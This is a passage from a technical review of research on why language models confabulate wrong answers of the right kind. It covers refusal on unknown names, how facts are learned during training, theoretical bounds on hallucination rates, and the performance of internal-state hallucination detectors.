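The additive account of recall explains why a model's answer about an unknown name is usually of the right kind. The model still identifies the kind of answer required, so the relation raises the scores of all answers of that kind. But an unknown subject may add about the same amount to each of those scores, so they differ only in how much the relation raises each one. If nothing else affected the scores, the model would give every unknown player the same birthplace.

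An unknown name can still be a clue. "Barnhorst" sounds German, which may be why the model chose Berlin. Karpathy's name was a more useful clue, because Haiku had enough information about him to choose a famous paper from the right field, though not one he wrote.

A refusal competes with every answer in the category. Suppose a model must name Batkin's sport in one word, and it gives the start of an apology a probability of 90% and the sports the other 10%, including 3% for basketball. Suppressing the apology completely would raise basketball to 30%, but basketball's share of the total probability on sports would stay at 30%. Suppressing the refusal therefore raises the category mass C but not the instance share s, which is the same pattern as in the failing model Y, even though no late choice has failed.

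In a full-sentence answer, the two decisions also come at different tokens. The opening words settle whether the model refuses, and the city comes several words later.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) provides some evidence that the two are separate. In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing the state before the first word away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers, but right answers stayed right. Pushing it towards refusal made most wrong answers open with a refusal, but only about a third of the replies were real refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its state, produced real refusals at the same rate. Pushing the state therefore seems to control how the reply begins, not which facts are available.

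### Refusing is not the default in every model

Kazei's model refused only questions about events after its training data ended, 147 in all. It refused none of 153 obscure questions about earlier events, and answered about two thirds of them wrongly. Asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, for instance, it confidently named the wrong actor instead of Rod Steiger. Kazei found a feature for refusals but none for invented answers, and suggests that the model invents an answer when it attempts a question as usual and the fact is missing.

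Brzezinka also found that activity inside all four families of models differed between real and invented Polish names, but only one of the twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, refused to answer. Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers about obscure names. A model's internal activity can therefore indicate that a name is unfamiliar without the model refusing to answer, and whether it refuses probably depends on its fine-tuning.

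In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) make the same point with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a simple classifier could perfectly separate invented places and people from real ones in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented ones. Steering the model along the direction that separated the two groups made it refuse less often. In all four models the researchers compared, the direction for detecting a fake name was nearly perpendicular to the direction for producing a refusal.

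### Does the model use the directions it can be steered with?

Steering along a direction can work even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. Che and Li (2026) tested this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, using Ferrando and colleagues' directions. They first repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown names. Refusals, including replies that expressed uncertainty or rejected the question, rose from 33.0% to 79.0%. The original method of matching stock phrases would have given 92.3%, so some replies that contained such a phrase weren't real refusals.

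They then set the unknown-name direction to fixed values at the last token of the name, using 400 new questions:

| Activity of the unknown-name direction | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.0% |
| High but natural (15.5) | 38.5% |
| As high as in steering (117.8) | 49.0% |

Without steering, the highest value was 31.7, so the published effect depended on values several times higher than any the model produces on such questions.

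In another test, Che and Li swapped natural values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Giving a known name the value from an unknown one produced only 12% of the normal difference in refusals, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. This is strong evidence that this one direction does not control refusals in Gemma 2 2B.

This doesn't show that familiarity is irrelevant. Che and Li also used a broader direction, the difference between the model's average states for unknown and known names. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving a known name an unknown name's value along this direction reproduced 89% of the normal difference in refusals. Giving an unknown name a known name's value removed only 7% of that difference, perhaps because other parts of the model hold the same information.

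Results from a larger model are also mixed. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown names fairly well, but steering with it did not improve the model's decisions about when to refuse. Switching off 200 features at once raised the share of wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and lowered the share of right answers from 8% to zero. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) report more success with directions for inventing facts about unknown names. They found these directions with a different set of prompts.

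### Errors about familiar names

The account leaves the Sydney error largely unexplained. Australia is a familiar name, so the default refusal should be off, and if the model answers Canberra when the question is worded differently, it was right to attempt an answer. Familiarity can explain why the model answered, but not why it chose Sydney. The same is true of the question about Einstein and Witten, where both names are famous and the models often knew both of the facts needed to answer.

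The label "unknown" could also cover names whose facts the model stored but failed to retrieve, since it only means that the model got every tested fact wrong.

Che and Li tested Gemma 2 2B on 500 pairs of names, each a common and a rare name for the same thing, such as the video game Battlefield Play4Free and its abbreviation, BFP4F. The model's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. So for some questions, the model had the fact but did not produce it when the prompt used the rare name.

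The known-name direction was less active for rare names, but this weaker familiarity signal does not seem to have caused the errors. When the researchers copied only that direction's value from the common name to the rare one, accuracy fell by 0.2 points. When they copied the whole state at the name's last token, about halfway through the network, accuracy rose by 10.6 points, nearly the full difference.

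Ruscio and Thompson had moved states at the last position of the prompt, where the model might already have chosen its answer. Che and Li changed only the state at the name, and the later layers then gave the right answer about as often as they did with the common name. In these cases, the error seems to have arisen before any late choice between answers, when the model failed to connect the rare name with what it had learned.

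## Learning the category before the fact during training

In Che and Li's test, the model had learned the fact but failed to find it under a rare name. A model can also give a wrong answer of the right kind because it has learned what kind of answer the question needs but not yet the answer. This delay occurs over the course of training rather than across the network's layers, but a readout can show the same pattern as a failed late choice, with high category mass C and low instance share s.

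### Learning about invented people

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. The researchers drew the attributes at random, so a person's name was no help in guessing them.

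They wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute. For a given person, 20 templates appeared in training and the other five only in tests, so a model couldn't score well by memorising sentences. The main model had eight layers and 44 million parameters, and it learned facts about 64,000 people.

At several points in training, the researchers measured the loss on the attributes, which is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the right value. They compared it with the lowest loss a model could reach if it knew how common each value was but nothing about any individual. Learning had three phases:

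1. The model quickly learned which values each attribute can take and how common they are.
2. The loss then stayed at the no-knowledge level, with accuracy near zero. This plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people.
3. Finally, the model gradually learned which values belonged to which person.

The phases also appeared in models with up to 400 million parameters and in one that used recurrence instead of attention.

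Suppose that 100 cities are equally common as birthplaces. A model at the plateau always names a city and is right 1% of the time. Its loss is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. (The list of fields of study in the experiment did have 100 entries, so 4.6 was the real no-knowledge loss for that attribute.)

Because the probability of the right answer is C × s, the loss splits into two parts:

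loss = −ln C − ln s

The table applies this to the 100 cities. It assumes each city is a single token in a vocabulary of 32,000, the size Zucchet and colleagues used.

| Stage of training | C | s | Loss from C | Loss from s | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, all tokens equally likely | 0.003 | 0.01 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 10.4 |
| Plateau | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Fact mostly learned | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

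The model can remove the first part of the loss by learning one rule that applies to everyone, but it has to learn a separate fact about each person to remove the second part.

### What changes during the plateau

The model's attention changes during the plateau even though the loss hardly does. In the first phase, when the model is about to predict a value, it attends much less to the person's name than to words such as "is a native of", which indicate the kind of value. Attention to the name then rises throughout the plateau.

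Zucchet and colleagues think this explains the delay. Until the model attends to the name, the correction for a wrong city barely reaches the computation at the name, where the MLPs need to store the fact. To test this, they saved a model's attention patterns at several points in training. They then trained new models from scratch, each using the saved patterns from one of those points in place of its own. A model given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Models given patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps learned more slowly than one given the patterns of an untrained model.

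So attention limits the speed of learning. The plateau may also have a statistical cause, since a model has to train on several biographies of the same person to learn that the city goes with the name. The researchers note that this would fit the longer plateaus in larger populations.

We can't infer the order of steps across layers from the order of learning. In these models, the attention that extracts facts developed first, and the MLPs stored most of the facts afterwards. But within a single prediction, MLPs first retrieve facts at the name, and a later attention layer then extracts the one needed to complete the sentence.

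Even a model with only one layer can learn the category before the fact. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved this in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, using simplified attention and assuming many more subjects than relations. At one stage of training, the model's predictions depend almost entirely on the relation, so when prompted for the capital of France, it gives the capital of a random country.

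They also trained such a model with eight possible answers per relation. Its loss levelled off at ln 8, about 2.1, before falling to zero. In a version with ordinary attention, they calculated a second loss that counted any answer of the right kind as correct, which amounts to −ln C. This loss reached zero while the full loss was still high, so C was close to 1 before the model had learned the individual facts, even though it had no earlier layer in which to settle the category.

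Nichani and colleagues also designed a one-layer model by hand that recalls every fact correctly. Its attention heads support every answer linked to the subject and every answer linked to the relation, and only the right answer gets both kinds of support. Chughtai and colleagues found a very similar sum in Pythia.

### Confident errors about new people

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their model on 16,000 people who did not appear in training. At the plateau, the model did as well as possible on these new people, because it gave each city a probability that matched how common it was. Once it started to learn facts about the people in its training data, its loss on new people rose above the no-knowledge level, because it had begun to favour particular wrong answers.

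In the example with 100 cities, suppose the model gives one city a probability of 50% for a new person and divides the rest equally among the other 99. The model is still right 1% of the time, since the person's birthplace is random, but its average loss rises from 4.6 to about 5.2.

These guesses may come from similar names in the training data, though the researchers leave this open. If so, a model could give different birthplaces to different unknown players even when their names contain no real clue. In a readout, one city would come to score higher than the others, as in the failing model Y, but the late layers would have no right answer to select. The model was less confident about new people than about those it had learned, so its errors were partly detectable.

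A model can also be at different stages for different people. In one run, the researchers made 8,000 of 128,000 people appear eight times as often as the rest. After 16,000 training steps, the model correctly predicted the attributes of the frequent group but was right only about half the time for the others.

Further training can also damage facts that a model has already learned. When the researchers fine-tuned their model on new people, its recall of facts about the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network without attention showed the same collapse, so fine-tuning probably damaged the stored facts rather than the way the model extracted them.

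### How many errors missing facts should cause

In the biographies, the researchers chose which people to leave out. For real training data, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a minimum error rate from how often facts appear. The result applies to models of any design after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

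Their argument links generating statements to classifying them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. To use a language model as the classifier, they count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They prove that

error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − V/E − δ

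V is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it. δ is a weak measure of calibration, meaning how well the model's probabilities match real frequencies.

The model can fail this test in two ways. If it gives a false statement a probability above the threshold, it will sometimes generate that statement. If it gives true statements probabilities below the threshold and δ is small, its own output must fall below the threshold about as often as real text does. Most of the output below the threshold has to be false, because false statements greatly outnumber true ones. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together.

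The researchers then apply this to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, extending an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They assume that:

- each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a fixed set and independently of all other questions, so that no pattern can help
- the training data contain no errors, although they may contain "I don't know" as a valid response
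- there is only one way to write each fact
- later questions come from the same distribution as those in training.

Let N be the number of training examples, and let S be the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Suppose that all the examples are birthdays, that 20% of them appear once, and that δ is zero. With 364 wrong dates per person, the minimum error rate is about 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

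The unavoidable errors are about facts missing from the training data, not facts that appear there once, which a model may well have memorised. The share of facts that appear once can be used to estimate how much is missing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of the next birthdays sampled will belong to people the sample left out. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

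Kalai and colleagues also describe a procedure that comes close to the minimum. It memorises every answer in the training data. For a question whose answer is not in the training data, it outputs "I don't know" at the correct rate and otherwise picks at random from the possible answers. With 100 possible cities, each guess has a 1% chance of being right, as at the plateau.

So it is normal for a calibrated model that lacks a fact to give a wrong answer from the right category. But the proof takes the set of possible answers as given, so the explanation for why a model stays within the category comes from the experiments with biographies.

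### Does the minimum apply to real models?

The main reply is that a model doesn't have to stay calibrated. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) confirmed in simulations that errors rise roughly in line with the share of facts that appear once in training. But when they gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, the models became less calibrated and in some cases made half as many errors.

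Kalai and colleagues accept this point, noting that a program could answer a fixed list of questions, say "I don't know" to everything else and never make an error, though it would be badly calibrated. Later training also made GPT-4 less calibrated, so the minimum doesn't apply directly to the assistants most people use.

*Innovation* (2026) makes a more technical criticism of Kalai and Vempala's original bound. For a large enough corpus, the bound no longer implies any minimum error rate without an added assumption about how regular the probabilities of facts are. In the 2025 version, the correction for sample size shrinks as the corpus grows, but that version assumes that right answers are completely random. Few real facts are like that, and a model that uses clues such as surnames can make fewer errors than the bound's minimum.

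### Why further training may not stop the guessing

Developers could train a model to admit that it doesn't know a birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know."

With 100 equally likely cities, a guess scores 0.01 points on average. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98. If the penalty is t/(1 − t), answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The researchers propose stating this rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

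*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested a simple way to reduce errors in GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

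That is good evidence that accuracy scores penalise caution, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from such scores. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model under different scoring rules. The argument also concerns only whether a model answers, not which city it names.

### Errors on facts that training repeats

A model that hasn't learned an obscure basketball player's birthplace and tends to guess can give the wrong one even if every layer works correctly.

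However, models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these facts appear repeatedly in training, as Kalai and colleagues point out in the 2026 version of their work. For capitals such as Australia's, S is therefore close to zero, so the bound doesn't predict any errors.

A misleading pattern could still cause such an error. In most countries the capital is also the largest city, and a model that relied on this pattern would answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) found in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* that small models trained on an artificial grammar learn broad patterns before narrow ones. The broadest word categories emerged by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. But the grammar contained no facts, and a large model has had ample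 opportunity to learn an exception as well known as Canberra.

Missing facts also cannot explain errors that disappear when the question is reworded. According to Calderon and colleagues' figures, when GPT-5 and Gemini 3 answered without reasoning, facts they had never stored could explain at most about a fifth of their failures to recall Wikipedia facts. The proportion is probably higher for the birthdays and birthplaces of people who hardly appear in the training data.

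## Predicting errors from intermediate layers

Missing facts, failed retrieval and strong associations can all lead a model to name the wrong city. A developer doesn't need to know the cause to catch such errors if the model's internal states differ in some way between right and wrong answers.

Researchers have built error detectors that use three kinds of signal. Some track the lens readout of particular tokens through the layers. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples to recognise internal states that tend to accompany errors. A third group measures how the internal states change from one layer to the next.

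The timing of the warning also matters, because a system can still refuse or look the fact up before the first answer token. Afterwards, it can only flag or replace what the model has written. A classifier can work on the model's state at the end of the prompt, and so can a lens readout if the researchers know in advance which tokens to follow. The main measures of change average over the tokens of a finished answer, so they work only afterwards.

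Most studies report a detector's AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Following "True" and "False" through the layers

In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* (March 2026), Lee and Yoshinaga restricted the possible answers so that they didn't have to wait for the model's answer. They gave six Llama and Qwen models a statement and told them to reply only "True" or "False". Before the reply, they decoded each layer with the logit lens and recorded the average logit for each of six groups of tokens: True, Yes, Correct, False, No and Incorrect. This gives up to 192 numbers for the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, while a single internal state has 4,096.

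A small neural network used these numbers to predict whether the statement was true. The 6,084 statements covered six subject areas, such as cities, and the researchers always tested the network on an area left out of training. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a classifier that used the whole state at one layer. So the readouts are compact and work on a new subject area.

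But Llama-3.1-8B's own replies were right 90.0% of the time, so the network would have corrected only slightly more replies than it made wrong. The gain was larger for weaker models. Llama-3.2-1B's replies were right 50.8% of the time, and the network reached 73.9%. Lee and Yoshinaga did not compare the network with the final probabilities of "True" and "False", so the result doesn't show how much the earlier layers add to those probabilities.

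In the readouts, "True" tended to rise before "False" regardless of the statement, and the gap between them stayed smaller when the model answered incorrectly. An early lead for the wrong word isn't enough to predict an error, though, because Deng found that the wrong word often leads early even when the model goes on to answer correctly.

### A warning at the start of the answer

Open questions are harder because nobody can list the relevant tokens beforehand. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA and MMLU. They then trained random forests to predict whether each answer was right.

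One version used the state at a single layer for the first output token, so it could give a warning as the answer begins. Its accuracy was about 75%. That sounds better than it is, because a detector can do fairly well by always predicting the more common outcome. These are the accuracies on TriviaQA:

| Model | Always predicting the more common outcome | State at the best layer | Logit lens features |
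|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 67.9% | 77.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.1% | 70.2% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5% | 78.5% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7% | 78.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.5% | 74.9% | 72.9% |

Predictions from the state at the first token improved on the simple guess by about 11 percentage points on average, but by only five for Gemma.

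For the classifier in the last column, Liu and colleagues recorded the entropy of the logit lens's prediction (how widely it spreads its probability), the rank of the token the model chose and similar quantities at every layer and token position. This classifier needs the finished answer. On TriviaQA, the lens features had a clearly higher average AUROC than the states (0.81 compared with 0.68), although the researchers consider the two nearly equal.

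A classifier trained on lens features from every layer except the last had a higher AUROC in every model than one trained on features from the last layer alone. This is good evidence that the final prediction doesn't contain the whole signal, although the better classifier had far more features, including those from the layers just before the last. When a classifier used all the layers, its most important features came from the last one.

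Asking a model how confident it was in its answer worked well in one case, Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. There, this method was 78.9% accurate, better than either classifier. For the Llama 2 models, it was barely better than always predicting the more common outcome.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each model and dataset, so the 75% is the accuracy on new questions from the same dataset. It doesn't measure how well a classifier would do on a different dataset.

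### Why a middle layer often works best

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, trained a hallucination classifier at every layer of several models. They found that the best classifier was always at an intermediate layer, but not always the same layer.

The researchers considered four reasons why intermediate layers might help predict errors. These layers might contain richer information about meaning, features closer to the detection task, less redundancy, or more independent information. For each reason, the researchers chose one or more measures that should identify a good layer, but none did so reliably. A refined version of one measure, the intrinsic dimension, worked better. The intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the states vary.

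To estimate it, they compare each state's distances to its two nearest neighbours among the states for other questions. If the dimension is d, then in theory

share of states with (second distance ÷ first distance) above μ = μ^(−d)

In two dimensions, a quarter of the states have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. In ten dimensions, only about one in a thousand do, so distance ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension.

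The estimate usually peaked in the middle layers and often rose to a second, higher peak near the end of the network. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning, and that the second appears because the last layers prepare the exact wording of the next token. At the end of an answer, the next token is often a full stop or a marker that ends the reply, so it makes sense that the last layers would be less useful there.

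The method picks the layer at the first clear peak. Its average AUROC over five question sets was 0.853 for Mistral-7B and 0.725 for Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the layer with the lowest loss on held-out examples gave 0.846 and 0.725, so the method's main advantage is speed. Its success doesn't prove that abstract meaning causes the first peak.

The position of the token a detector uses also matters. When asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, the Llama model began with "No" but ended with "So the answer is yes". A detector that uses the last token gets a state that reflects this contradiction. All the methods improved when Wang and colleagues cut answers off after the first sentence, but a detector still has to wait for the model to finish that sentence.

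The difference between middle and last layers can be small. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested three models on three datasets of prepared right and wrong answers. A standard linear classifier had an average AUROC of 0.952 at the best layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.918 at the last.

They also found that the signal in these datasets was simple. Most of it lay along a single direction:

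δ = average state for wrong answers − average state for right answers

risk score = h · δ

where h is the state at the end of the answer. This score alone had an AUROC of 0.834. When the researchers removed the direction from the states, a classifier trained on what remained did no better than guessing. More complicated classifiers didn't improve on the linear one.

### Measuring what each layer adds

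Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, argue that a detector should use the changes between layers instead of the states themselves. The change at a layer, Δ, is the sum of the attention output a and the MLP output m. The two parts are hard to separate because the MLP computes m from a state that already includes a. The ICR score therefore measures something less direct. For each answer token and layer, the calculation has three steps:

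1. Average the attention that the token gives to each token in the text over all the heads.
2. Measure how far Δ points towards each of those tokens' states, and turn the results into a distribution with a softmax:

   pull towards token j = Δ · x(j) ÷ ‖x(j)‖

3. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, using only the tokens that get the most attention.

A low score means the state moved towards the tokens it attended to, so attention probably drove the change, while a high score means the MLP probably contributed more. The ICR Probe averages each layer's scores over the whole answer and passes these averages to a small neural network.

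The link to attention contributes less than this design suggests. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention pattern with a uniform one, the AUROC for Gemma-2-9B on HaluEval fell only from 0.844 to 0.799, so most of the signal comes from how widely the change spreads over the tokens.

They also removed a third of Gemma's layers at a time:

| Layers used | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
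|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 |
| Without the early third | 0.783 | 0.805 | 0.813 | 0.789 |
| Without the middle third | 0.777 | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.720 |
| Without the late third | 0.729 | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.766 |

The middle layers mattered most on three datasets and the late layers on HaluEval. However, the probe averages over the answer's tokens, so some of the signal may be an effect of the wrong answer. Once a model has written "Sydney", even the early layers can process that word at later positions. The results therefore don't show that most errors start in the middle of the network.

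The probe is unreliable for single tokens. In the incorrect answer "The Vietnam War draft", it gave "Vietnam" only a 19% chance of being correct, but gave "The" 98% and the full stop 99%. In the correct answer "The Cree", it wrongly gave a blank space only a 6% chance. In the incorrect answer "18.5 hectares" (the right answer was 100 hectares), it gave the digit 8 a 99% chance and "hectares", the right unit, only 4%. The researchers conclude that common words act as noise when the probe averages over an answer.

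Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, get better results with a simpler quantity. At each layer, they apply the logit lens to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, and record only the entropy of each readout:

H = −Σ p · log p

summed over all tokens in the vocabulary. This combines a lens trajectory with a measure of what each layer adds. The table compares it with the ICR Probe on TriviaQA, the most relevant of their four datasets because its questions come without a passage to read. SAPLMA is an earlier detector that classifies internal states, and perplexity measures how improbable the model finds the text.

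| Model | Perplexity | SAPLMA | ICR Probe | TriLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.754 | 0.777 | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.704 | 0.830 | 0.775 | 0.810 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.709 | 0.759 | 0.740 | 0.886 |

TriLens beat the ICR Probe in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 12.1 points on a 100-point scale. The single layer whose entropy best predicted errors was early or in the middle of the network for some datasets that supply a passage, but near the last layer for TriviaQA. So when a model has to recall a fact, the most useful uncertainty may be close to the uncertainty of its final prediction.

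### Comparing the detectors with the final probability

A signal from the intermediate layers is worth the extra work only if it predicts errors better than the model's final probabilities do. Most of the detectors do this in their own papers. On TriviaQA, however, Zhang and colleagues' ICR Probe beat perplexity by only 0.02 to 0.07, a much smaller lead than on HaluEval.

Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, trained a classifier on the states of all layers at the end of the answer. In four of the five models tested, the classifier's AUROC, averaged over three sets of questions, was 0.08 to 0.10 higher than that of a measure based on the output probabilities. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most recent of the five, it was slightly lower, at 0.690 compared with 0.697.

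Such comparisons usually favour the detector in one respect, because it has learned from labelled examples and the raw probability has not. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, a comparison of 22 methods, also trained a classifier on the output probabilities of an answer's tokens. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Signal | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, no training | 0.51 | 0.56 |
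| Classifier trained on log-probabilities | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| SAPLMA, trained on internal states | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Training closed about half of the gap. The internal states still seem to add something, but comparing them with the untrained probability about doubles their apparent contribution.

### New datasets and the model's own errors

A more basic problem with many of these tests is that the model being examined didn't make the errors. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers, and the detector uses another model's states as it processes them. If that model would correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital, it will give "Sydney" a low probability, whereas in a real error the model produced "Sydney" itself.

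Detectors that work on prepared answers can lose most of their advantage over guessing when the model writes its own. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's classifier, DRIFT, uses the differences between states at four upper layers. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Lee and colleagues saw a larger drop with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA. Their classifier scored 0.943 on prepared answers, but the direction δ from those answers scored 0.477 on the model's own, slightly worse than guessing. The direction that separated right from wrong in the model's own answers was almost perpendicular to δ.

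Hussain and Kantarcioglu blame shortcuts in the text, and note that a simple word comparison scored 0.98 on HaluEval. This is weaker evidence than the drop to 0.62, because the comparison uses the reference answer, which detectors don't have in practice. The same comparison scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so some of SAPLMA's 0.91 there may also come from the wording.

On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to a supplied text, SAPLMA and DRIFT did no better than guessing. According to the paper's text, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 here, but its table lists 0.78 for a method that measures how much the states vary across ten sampled answers.

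Results on transfer between datasets are mixed. When Zhang and colleagues trained the ICR Probe on one dataset and tested it on another, its AUROC dropped by an average of 8.6% but stayed at 0.66 or higher. In Yang and colleagues' version of this test, TriLens averaged 0.848 and the ICR Probe 0.738. But DRIFT fell from 0.804 on HaluBench to 0.595 on TruthfulQA and 0.522 on RAGTruth. Lee and colleagues found that the directions δ from different datasets were nearly perpendicular to each other, even though all the datasets used prepared answers. The average entropy of a readout may transfer better than a direction in the residual stream because it doesn't depend on the subject matter.

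The researchers trained a separate detector for each model. Their success with a dozen models therefore shows that the training method works widely, but it doesn't show that a detector trained on one model would work on another. A developer would still need labelled answers from each new model. The closest test of transfer to new relations is Lee and Yoshinaga's, which left out whole subject areas but used only "True" or "False" answers.

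### Errors with a real association behind them

An average score can also hide a kind of error that a detector nearly always misses. Cheang and colleagues tested this on the two groups of errors they had separated by blocking attention to the subject. Associated errors, such as naming Chicago as Obama's birthplace, depend strongly on the subject, unlike unassociated errors, such as guessing "Portland" for a person the model knows nothing about.

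They built the test from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and turned each into an unfinished sentence. LLaMA-3-8B completed 3,506 of the 12,293 sentences correctly, and Mistral-7B completed 3,354. For each kind of error, the researchers trained detectors on 1,000 errors and 1,000 right answers, tested them on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. The AUROCs were:

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
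|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| State at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The detectors found most unassociated errors and did poorly on associated ones. The last row uses only the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, not the model. Page views alone scored 0.87 on LLaMA's unassociated errors, so a detector can get a high score mainly by recognising obscure subjects.

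Associated errors are hard to detect because the model produces them through much the same internal process as right answers. For unassociated errors, the state at the subject was about 5% weaker in LLaMA's middle layers. At layer 25, the states at the last position varied widely between questions for right answers and associated errors, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. For unassociated errors the similarity was about 0.5, probably because little information about the subject had reached that position and the states mostly reflected the wording of the question.

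Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the result is true. The evidence is good, but their method of sorting errors exaggerates the contrast. They sorted errors by the effect of blocking attention to the subject, so any signal related to that effect, most clearly attention to the subject itself, will separate unassociated errors from right answers more easily. In a test that played no part in the sorting, they also corrupted the states at the subject and at the last position, and associated errors again behaved like right answers.

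The state at the last token still scored 0.69 for LLaMA's associated errors, so it contains a weak signal beyond recall. This signal is stronger than the one from the answer's probability.

Associated errors, which detectors tend to miss, are concentrated among well-known subjects. For roughly the least popular third of subjects, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular group, the shares were 34% and 14%, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. Australia is a well-known subject with a strong link to Sydney, so an answer of "Sydney" would probably be an associated error.

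The same difference limits attempts to train a model to refuse. After fine-tuning to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it used to answer correctly. After fine-tuning on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions even of the same kind.

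### How many alarms would be right

Most of these tests used about as many wrong answers as right ones. In practice, errors may be much rarer, in which case most alarms can be false even if the detector is good.

Suppose that a detector catches 88% of errors and clears 88% of right answers, which is about how well the 2024 trajectory classifier would do if its accuracy were the same for both. If a model gives 10,000 answers and 5% are wrong, the results are:

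| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 440 | 60 | 500 |
| Right answers | 1,140 | 8,360 | 9,500 |
| **Total** | **1,580** | **8,420** | **10,000** |

The share of alarms that are right is

440 ÷ 1,580 ≈ 28%

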